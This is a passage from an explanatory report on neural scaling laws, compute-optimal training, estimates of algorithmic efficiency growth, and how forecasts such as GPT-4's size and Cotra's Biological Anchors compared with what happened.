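| Boundary operator, growing from two cores to four | 1.30 | 1.55 |

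Extra depth alone gave a constant gain, while the boundary operator and growth gave gains that rose with compute. The fitted exponent was 0.1113 for the standard transformer and 0.1168 for the growing one. Reusing a single core's parameters for every pass (the "recursion" of the title) increased the compute needed by a roughly constant factor and did not improve the exponent.

To test the fit, Chen and colleagues trained a growing model that reached 7.4 billion parameters, using eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. They estimate its gain at 1.8 relative to the standard transformer's extended curve and project a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ operations.

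This change in exponent is small compared with that from the switch from LSTMs to transformers. By the formula for a growing gain, the standard transformer's compute would have to rise about 10²¹-fold for the gain to grow tenfold, versus 3,800-fold for that switch.

The study also suggests why earlier researchers might have missed such an effect. The boundary operator's gain stopped growing when Chen and colleagues increased only the width of their models. Hestness and colleagues had enlarged their LSTMs by widening the layers, and Bansal and colleagues had compared architectures at a fixed size, so neither experiment could have revealed an advantage that appears only as networks get deeper.

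### How far to trust a fitted exponent

Very different exponents can fit the same data. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022), in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, measured the error of an image-recognition transformer after training on up to 500 million examples. Curves with exponents from 0.24 to 0.40 fit almost equally well, because changing the assumed minimum error can compensate for changing the exponent. The best fit had an exponent of 0.24, but 0.40 best predicted the error beyond a billion examples. The researchers therefore recommend judging a scaling law by how well it predicts larger runs.

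By that standard, the growth study's 7.4-billion-parameter run is better evidence than its fitted exponents. The gain's rise from 1.30 to 1.55 is also better evidence, since it comes from comparing trained models within the measured range. The projection to 10²⁵ operations has much less support.

Uneven tuning can hide a change in the exponent or make one appear where there is none. Chen and colleagues tuned each architecture separately. When they gave the boundary-operator model the standard transformer's settings, its gain no longer grew with scale. When they instead used each design's small-model settings at every size, the new designs looked better than they should have, because an unsuitable learning rate hurt the standard transformer most. Uneven tuning could also have distorted the estimate for LSTMs.

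The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes in the parameters, may matter too. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a simple mathematical model in which only the last layer learns. With data roughly as uneven as language, loss fell faster with model size under a more sophisticated method (an exponent of 0.31) than under ordinary gradient descent (0.12). If a new architecture arrives together with a new optimizer, researchers could attribute the improvement to the wrong one. The effect may be weaker in real language models. Ramani and Jain cite a study in which the speed-up from newer optimizers shrank from about 1.4 times in small models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

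Together, the experiments suggest that the exponent changes when a design alters how a network uses earlier text or its own depth, but most modifications seem to change only the coefficient.

### Efficiency growth depends on the baseline

When architectures have different scaling exponents, the measured rate of progress in training methods depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale, while their efficiency relative to dense transformers stays constant at 2x.

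A forecast that combines the LSTM and transformer baselines counts the transformer's advantage twice. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. With the 63% yearly growth in efficiency, this is equivalent to a 6.7-fold yearly increase for LSTMs, which cuts reducible loss by 12% on the LSTM curve. On the transformer curve, the 4.1-fold increase alone gives the same 12% cut. A forecaster who applied the 6.7-fold increase to the transformer curve would predict a 16% cut. Over five years, the predicted cut would be 59% instead of 48%.

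To use an efficiency trend, a forecaster therefore needs to know its baseline and extend the curve that belongs to it.

### Improvements that small tests miss

Hestness and colleagues suggested that developers could compare architectures on small datasets and scale up the winner. This works if the architectures' exponents are equal, but if they differ, developers may choose the wrong design, as they would have in the speech experiments.

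Suppose a new design has a gain of 0.8 in a test where the old one uses 10¹⁸ operations, so it needs 25% more compute to do equally well. If the exponents are equal, the gain will still be 0.8 when the old design uses 10²⁴ operations. If the exponents differ as much as in the growth study, the gain will be about 1.5. If they differ as much as those for LSTMs and transformers, it will be about 38. The small test would have the same discouraging result in all three cases.

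Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers may need large amounts of compute both to discover such improvements and to benefit from them. A forecaster who sees only published small-scale results could therefore have no warning of a large gain. Testing at several sizes helps, but the trend can be hard to see. In the growth study, the gain rose by only about 9% for each tenfold increase in compute, which a developer comparing two neighbouring sizes could easily mistake for noise.

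## How much of the gain came from data and training choices

Forecasts based on size can also fail when the architecture stays the same. Between 2020 and 2022, developers followed a scaling law that favoured very large transformers. Then Chinchilla, a transformer with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, outperformed Gopher with the same training compute, mainly because it was trained on more text. Text and training methods have kept improving since, so anyone comparing an old model with a new one can mistake gains from data and training for gains from architecture.

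### Two rules for dividing compute

Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 how a developer should divide a growing compute budget between model size and training data. In their fits, the best number of parameters grew as C^0.73 and the best number of tokens as C^0.27, where C is compute. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) note in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that this law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

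Hoffmann and colleagues reached a different answer by three methods. In one, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets and found the size with the lowest loss for each budget. This best parameter count grew as compute to the power of 0.49. Taking the lowest loss at each level of compute from training runs of different lengths gave an exponent of 0.50, and their formula for loss gave 0.46. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow at about the same rate, each roughly tripling when compute rises tenfold.

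At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives 500 to 800 billion parameters, depending on how many tokens the model processes in each training step. Hoffmann and colleagues' methods gave 40 to 70 billion.

DeepMind tested the newer rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as it used for Gopher. Both models were transformers with 80 layers, but Chinchilla's layers were half as wide. Chinchilla still answered 73.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly, compared with 63.6% for Gopher. Among mixture-of-experts models, factual recall had seemed to follow the total parameter count. Chinchilla's result suggests that this holds only for models trained on similar amounts of text.

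The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of the same text sources. Hoffmann and colleagues had only these two large runs to compare, but their 400 smaller runs support the same conclusion.

Their formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute the old rule wasted. With the best division of compute, a developer could have reached Gopher's predicted loss with about 28% of the operations, a compute-equivalent gain of 3.6. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 to correct what they considered small errors. Their constants, listed in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give a gain of 2.3. Either figure is similar to the gain from mixture of experts, but dividing compute better required no new design.

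The old rule also falls further behind the best division of compute as compute grows. If tokens increase only as C^0.27, the part of the loss due to limited data, B/D^β, shrinks as C^(−0.27β). With Hoffmann and colleagues' β of 0.28, the exponent is about 0.08, compared with 0.154 for the best division. As this part of the loss comes to dominate, a developer following the 2020 rule ends up on a curve about half as steep as the best one for the same network, so a difference in slope does not prove a difference in architecture.

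### Errors in the first law

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues had drawn a wrong conclusion because of their learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, and Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, even when they measured the loss early.

Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with over 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the 2020 result, then corrected the method one step at a time. The table shows their results on a collection of web pages. The last column gives the range of the best ratio of tokens to parameters across compute budgets.

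| Method | Exponent for parameters | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Counting the output layer's operations | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Matching the schedule to each run | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The output layer turns the network's final list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left its operations out of their compute estimates. In Porian and colleagues' models, the omission understated compute by about 10% at the largest sizes and 90% at the smallest.

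Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Small models on small budgets should have finished training before that point, so they needed extra tokens to get past the warmup. This made small models seem to need a lot of text and large ones relatively little.

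At half a million tokens each, the training steps were also too big for small models, whose best runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this and applied a correction that lowered their exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. Porian and colleagues lowered their exponent to Hoffmann and colleagues' value by choosing suitable settings for each model size. They did this even with a constant learning rate, so the schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed made little difference.

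*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* attributes more of the discrepancy to Kaplan and colleagues' decision not to count the embedding parameters at the network's input. Pearce and Song used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to simulate training runs at the model sizes in the 2020 study. When they counted parameters and compute as that study had, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

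The two explanations overlap, and in both the problem comes from small models. An error that affects small models more than large ones changes the slope of the fitted line. Parameter counts misled researchers here even though every model in the fit was a transformer.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a conflict in their own results. They estimated that avoiding overfitting required training tokens to grow with compute as C^0.54, about twice the exponent they recommended. At large enough scales, their compute law therefore predicted a lower loss than their data law allowed. They estimated that this would begin at around a trillion parameters and 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and speculated that transformers might by then have learned all the reliable information in text. Megatron-Turing NLG used about that much compute. Hoffmann and colleagues' division of compute between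 parameters and tokens largely removes the conflict, because parameters grow more slowly and tokens faster.

### Old and new text, old and new recipes

Chinchilla's advantage came mostly from the amount of text, but its quality matters too. An experiment published in September 2026 compared improvements in text with improvements in models. The researchers trained small models using combinations of seven published training recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, and seven public text collections from the same period. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the web and uses a trained classifier to select useful pages.

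The runs used between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ operations. At each budget, the researchers searched for the best split between parameters and tokens, so that no recipe would suffer from a poor choice of size. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, because losses on different text collections are not comparable. The table shows the compute-equivalent gains from 2019 to 2025 at the largest budget. The combined total for both changes is calculated from its yearly rate.

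| What changed | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

Better text contributed more than three times as much to the gain as better recipes. The recipe gain covers architecture as well as changes in optimizers, learning-rate schedules and initial parameter values, so architecture alone probably contributed less than 3.7.

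The researchers concluded that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, because adding their effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But if the compute gains were independent, they would multiply to about 44x, and the combined gain was only about 15x. The benefits may partly overlap, although noise in the tests could also explain part of the gap.

All seven recipes in the experiment were for transformers, beginning with GPT-2, so it did not measure the biggest change in architecture, the switch from LSTMs to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a gain in the hundreds from that switch at 2023 budgets. The result therefore limits how much of the gain in small models can be attributed to later refinements of the transformer, but it does not show that architecture has mattered less than data over the whole history of language models.

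The ratio may also be different in large models. The researchers' largest compute budget was about 330,000 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3's. A small model can store less than a large one, so it benefits from a carefully chosen collection. A large model can learn from more text, and strict filtering may leave so little that the developer has to repeat it many times. In that case, a bigger collection of lower average quality can work better. The experiment barely tested the benefit of more text, because a run of 10¹⁹ operations needs only about 6 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText could supply.

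Model improvements, by contrast, may help more at scale. Several of them keep training stable or reduce memory use in large models, which lets developers use budgets that would otherwise be impractical. Such changes show little benefit in tests on small models.

The choice of tests also matters. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and court opinions, scored lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The tests mostly used ordinary English prose, so they measured little of what a model might learn from those sources. A programming test could have ranked the collections differently. The experiment left out text written by other AI models, material written by paid experts, and all training after pretraining.

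### How fast efficiency has grown

Most estimates of progress in training methods come from comparing published models to see how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same performance. These estimates don't separate the effects of architecture and data. Researchers often call the result algorithmic progress, but it includes gains from better data, so Epoch AI prefers the term software progress.

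Ho and colleagues' 2024 survey of language models from 2012 to 2023 put the gain at about 3 times a year for pretraining. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues used benchmark scores instead of loss and estimated about 6 times a year. They assumed that a model's capability score S depends on its training compute C as

S = k log C + b

where k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by 8 points in a year and k is 10, the year's improvement is equivalent to 10^(8/10), or 6.3, times as much compute. With k at 8, the same rise would be equivalent to 10 times. These numbers are only an example, but they show why the result is sensitive to k. Ho and colleagues estimated k from just 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families.

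A December 2025 analysis estimated much faster progress. It covered models released between 2023 and 2025 and measured how quickly later developers caught up with earlier models. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, it tracked the least training compute any model had needed to reach that score. This minimum fell by a median factor of 16 a year across the scores, and by a factor of nearly 60 in an average that gave more weight to scores with better data.

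The next table shows how much the estimates differ when extended over two years.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Gain over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale experiment | Public recipes and text, up to 10¹⁹ operations | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss | about 3 | about 9 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores | about 6 | about 36 |
| Catching up with earlier models | Least training compute for a given benchmark score | 16 to 60 | 256 to 3,600 |

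Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's ability with about 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Ho and colleagues' main estimate in 2025 excluded models known to be distilled, but the catch-up analysis included them.

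The catch-up analysis also used each model's score at its highest reasoning setting but generally included only pretraining compute, so it counted the gains from post-training and long reasoning without all the compute they required. In one of its examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. But it was also a mixture-of-experts model with different training data, and it reasoned at length before answering, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

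The individual results behind the catch-up estimate range from about 2 times a year for one score to 30,000 times a year for another, partly because companies differ in efficiency at any given time. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less estimated compute, a difference too large to come from a week of improvement in Anthropic's methods.

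The same differences affect the statistical estimates. Anson Ho, lead author of both papers, writes in Epoch AI's overview that one of them treated every company's methods as equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate much too high or too low. Ho calls the objection potentially devastating because the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

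Ho's best guess is that methods, including post-training, become about 10 times as efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Even the central figure is hard to explain by architecture alone. At that rate, methods would have become about a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks that better data explains much of the difference and that some improvements help more at larger budgets, but he is not sure that these account for the full factor of a million.

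Forecasters can use a catch-up rate to predict when smaller developers will match today's best models. But applying that rate to the frontier would probably overstate progress, because the best models have no stronger public model to learn from.

### Gains after pretraining

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, though compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Anthropic has much better data on its own training runs than outside researchers do, so his statement is strong evidence that compute alone cannot explain recent progress. But algorithmic progress can include any improvement in training, so the statement does not show that new architectures were responsible.

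Anthropic's models show how much factors other than architecture can contribute. Like GPT-4o and o3, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but differed in ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the three Claude models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. A better architecture or better pretraining text would normally have lowered the loss, so the more likely cause is reinforcement learning, to which the article attributes the gains. The exact scores are less certain because Anthropic did not test all the models in the same way.

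## Published forecasts compared with what happened

Most of the failed forecasts described so far are reconstructions of the errors someone would have made by extending a curve for LSTMs, dense transformers or models that answer immediately. Fewer people published numerical forecasts. Those who did worked from parameter count, training compute, loss or earlier test scores, and their errors arose at different steps.

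### GPT-4 and 100 trillion parameters

In May 2020, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2, published 15 months earlier. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, joked that extrapolating GPT-3's performance suggested the answer to life, the universe and everything was 4.398 trillion parameters, which is 2 to the power of 42.

In August 2021, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told *Wired* that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and was several years away. He said he based this on conversations with OpenAI. The writer Alberto Romero spread the figure in an article that compared it with the roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons in a human brain. The figure was reasonable as an extrapolation, since at the pace of growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3, the largest model would have reached 100 trillion parameters by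 about January 2022.

According to notes from an online meetup in September 2021, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3 but would use far more compute. In January 2023, two months before GPT-4's release, he dismissed the 100 trillion parameter figure and said that people who believed it would be disappointed.

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. In 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that it was a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, about 280 billion of them active for each token, and that OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. That implies 6 × (280 × 10⁹) × (13 × 10¹²), or 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵. If the report is right, Feldman's figure was about 55 times too high for total parameters and 360 times too high for active ones. Altman's forecast was much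 better, because GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as GPT-3 with only 1.6 times as many active parameters, although it had ten times as many in total.

The 100-trillion-parameter forecast started from the wrong parameter count. Training a dense model of that size on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would have taken 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, about eight times as many as GPT-4. But Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that a model needs roughly 20 tokens per parameter to make good use of its compute. At that ratio, a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 2,000 trillion tokens and 1.2 × 10³⁰ operations, more than 50,000 times GPT-4's compute.

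After GPT-4, the leading models shrank. In December 2024, Ege Erdil of Epoch AI used speed and price to estimate that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, and warned that either number could easily be off by a factor of two. Speed is a clue to size because a system has to read a model's parameters from memory to generate each token. Eight Nvidia H100 GPUs can together read about 27 terabytes per second, or 200 billion one-byte parameters at most 134 times per second. A model that generates more than 134 tokens per second for one user on this hardware must use fewer parameters per token or produce several tokens each time it reads them.

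Models later grew again. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out. Kimi K3, released almost five years after Feldman's remark, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but that is still less than 3% of the predicted number.

### A successful forecast of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from compute instead of parameter count. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company trained a series of small models with the same methods, each using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured their loss on code from its internal codebase, which was not in the training data, and fitted a power law with an irreducible loss, the same form as L = E + kC^(−a). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this curve to predict the final loss very accurately.

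OpenAI's forecast extrapolated over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, so a small error in the exponent would have mattered. Hoffmann and colleagues' constants imply a compute exponent of 0.154, so the reducible loss would fall to 24% of its starting value over that range. If the true exponent were 10% lower, 28% would remain, and the forecast of reducible loss would be off by about 15%. OpenAI's success therefore shows that a carefully measured curve can stay accurate over four orders of magnitude.

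OpenAI could make such a forecast only because it knew how much compute it would use and kept the training method and test text the same. An outsider in 2021 knew neither the method nor the budget. The fitted curve also would not have applied to later models trained in a different way.

OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would program, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It set aside the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and predicted GPT-4's success in each group from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

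Another test asks whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. Extending the trend would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse still, even though the forecast of its loss was right.

### Extrapolating test scores

*Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, published by Lukas Finnveden in December 2020, forecast the benchmark scores of future GPT models. OpenAI had tested eight sizes of GPT-3 on dozens of benchmarks. Finnveden related the scores to the models' loss, then used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law to estimate how much compute it would take to lower the loss further. Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would require at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute. Finnveden would have been somewhat surprised if a hundred times were enough, and thought it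 more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times would be enough.

GPT-4 had only about 70 times GPT-3's compute. These are OpenAI's results for both models on three of the benchmarks, with slightly different prompts.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.3% | 95.3% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 77.7% | 87.5% |
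| ARC Challenge (school science questions) | 51.5% | 96.3% |

GPT-4 was already close to the ceiling on ARC Challenge and on HellaSwag, where people score about 95.6%, but it was still some way below it on WinoGrande. Finnveden's forecast was therefore too pessimistic on at least some of the tests.

Much of the error probably came from predicting loss from compute. As a rough check, if GPT-4 counts as a dense model with 280 billion parameters, its reported size and data imply a reducible loss of 0.14 under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, compared with 0.31 for GPT-3. Reaching 0.14 by scaling up GPT-3 under the 2020 rule, with much larger models and only slightly more text, would have taken about 5,000 times GPT-3's compute. The estimate of a thousandfold or more was therefore reasonable for GPT-3's recipe, which OpenAI no longer followed.

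Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast even when the loss is known. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) notes that researchers have had less success predicting specific abilities from scale than predicting loss. One reason is that a model's choice also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 gets the question right if the most likely wrong answer has 0.25, but gets it wrong if that answer has 0.35. The loss is the same in both cases because it measures only the probability of the right answer.

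### Forecasts from recent scores

Forecasters can avoid some of these steps by starting from recent test scores instead of model size. In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, forecast results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the actual results.

| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the forecast | After o3's results | Median forecast | Result |
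|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | not given | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | not given | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, 20 points too low on Cybench, and off by a moderate amount on the other two. This is a good record for a year in which reasoning models changed the trend. But the forecasts covered only about a year, and many respondents had already seen o3's results, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Those respondents only had to judge how far developers would take reasoning models, not foresee their arrival.

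The same people forecast consequences less accurately. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave a median probability of 30% that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. A single event does not refute a 30% forecast, but the respondents' explanations show that many had underestimated how much models could help people without expert knowledge.

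### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020) made a much longer-range forecast of when a developer could afford to train artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can. Cotra made several estimates of the compute required. Some were based on the computation in a human brain, and one on the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations. Cotra combined the estimates and calculated when enough compute would be available, with the most likely dates around the 2050s.

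The calculation used effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by how efficiently developers use them. If a developer has twice the compute and methods that need half as much for the same result, effective compute quadruples. In principle, this measure can account for new architectures, because a better design raises efficiency, but the forecaster has to know how fast efficiency will grow.

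Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in March 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on a 2025 comparison by John Crox. Cotra had come fairly close on spending and the price of computation. The big error was in efficiency, which Cotra expected to grow by about 30% a year. Epoch AI's figure was 200%, a yearly factor of 3.0 instead of 1.3. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 65.

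Alexander's review gives 3.6 both as the measured yearly growth factor for raw compute and as the growth factor for effective compute that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated the model in 2023, had expected. Multiplying the measured 3.6 by the measured efficiency growth of 3.0 gives 10.8, which matches Alexander's total of 10.7 except for rounding. If the expected total was also 3.6, and efficiency was expected to grow by a factor of 1.3, then the expected growth in raw compute was a factor of about 2.8. In that case Cotra underestimated compute too, but by much less than efficiency.

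### The AlexNet study

The 30% figure came mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six later image networks and recorded how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. The required compute had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year.

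Cotra deliberately slowed this rate down because researchers can aim directly at a well-defined test such as ImageNet, but nobody could yet measure progress towards general intelligence. General intelligence might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. At a gain of 30% a year, the required compute halves every 32 months, twice as long as in the study. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about 30% of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0, and the study's estimate accounts for the other 70%.

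Alexander attributes the study's low figure to the fact that matching AlexNet had become easy, with most of the possible savings already made, while frontier models still had a lot of room to improve. Scale-dependent improvements would also make the figure low. A study that fixes performance at the 2012 level uses less and less compute over time, so it misses any advance whose gain appears only in large runs. The small language-model experiment published in September 2026 also used small compute budgets and found a rate similar to the AlexNet study's, 57% a year.

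The size of Cotra's error is uncertain because estimates of efficiency growth at the frontier vary widely. The 3.0 figure matches Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate from pretraining loss. If Anson Ho's later best guess of about 10, which includes post-training, is right, the error was much larger.

The effect on the date depends on how fast raw compute grows. Alexander puts the gap at about 12 orders of magnitude. The table shows how long it would take to close at constant growth rates.

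| Yearly growth in raw compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | Years to gain 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 1.3 times | 18 |
| 3.6 times | 3.0 times | 12 |
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 29 |
| 2 times | 3.0 times | 15 |

The mistake about efficiency delays the forecast by only six years if compute grows quickly, but by about 14 if it grows more slowly. Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly once it became a noticeable share of the economy, so the efficiency term strongly influenced the later decades of the forecast. This is consistent with Alexander's view that correcting the efficiency mistake alone would have brought the forecast close to current expectations. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, the forecast date moved to 2030.

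Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed at the time that this part relied on one paper about image classifiers, but mainly criticized the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such quantities instead of ranges that could change over time. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the current median.

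### Whether a new paradigm overtook the calculation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI risk, objected to the whole method. He distrusted the biological estimates and expected a fundamentally different way of building AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Someone in 1900 could not have predicted when aeroplanes would arrive by adding up the resources needed to fly one with the methods of the time. He also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. Either way, the date would be earlier than Cotra's.

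Alexander replies that no such shift has happened. The scaling laws have mostly held, and better methods have acted as a multiplier on compute, as Cotra assumed. Alexander agrees that test-time compute changed the trend in 2024, but considers the change too small to matter over 12 orders of magnitude. In Alexander's view, Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date but wrong about the reason, because deep learning itself progressed faster than the model predicted.

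The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a new paradigm. On Epoch AI's index, reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to at least 3.8 times the pretraining compute, or a little over half an order of magnitude. A single gain of that size barely changes a forecast for the 2050s, which supports Alexander. But according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A lasting change in the growth rate affects such a forecast far more than a single gain does.

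Forecasters can count any improvement in results as a rise in efficiency after the fact, so the effective compute framework can accommodate either kind of change and is hard to refute. But it gives an accurate date only if the forecaster knows in advance how fast efficiency will rise, and a new way of building or using models would change that rate. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still has some merit, even if nothing since 2020 counts as a new paradigm.

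### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, Pachocki published a record of OpenAI's models' losses on the company's own code. It allows a check on what a forecaster would have concluded from loss alone, the first such check for a leading company's models over several years, though it contains no old forecasts. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures, and the perplexities here are calculated from them.

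| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2's loss differed little from that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. GPT-5, released a few months before GPT-5.2, scored about 24 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, but a forecaster who had known OpenAI's loss in advance and relied on it would have expected ability to stagnate.

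Then the loss began to fall quickly. Cotra and Denain, both by then at the evaluator METR, fitted two straight lines to the data and put the break in February 2026. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At the earlier rate, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years, until about the start of 2030. At the later rate, it would take about a year.

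The factor of seven depends on how the lines are fitted. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that METR now gives a range of four to ten, and that neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own shows a matching break in early 2026. The two measures therefore diverged twice, first when ability grew faster without a matching change in loss, and then when loss began to fall faster without a visible change in how fast ability grew.

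Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggest a possible explanation. Models may differ both in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before answering. Models can write at length when tested for the indices, so the indices reflect both qualities, while pretraining loss reflects only the first. If OpenAI mainly improved how much its models gained from writing more tokens until 2025, and then shifted towards improving text prediction, the indices could rise smoothly throughout.

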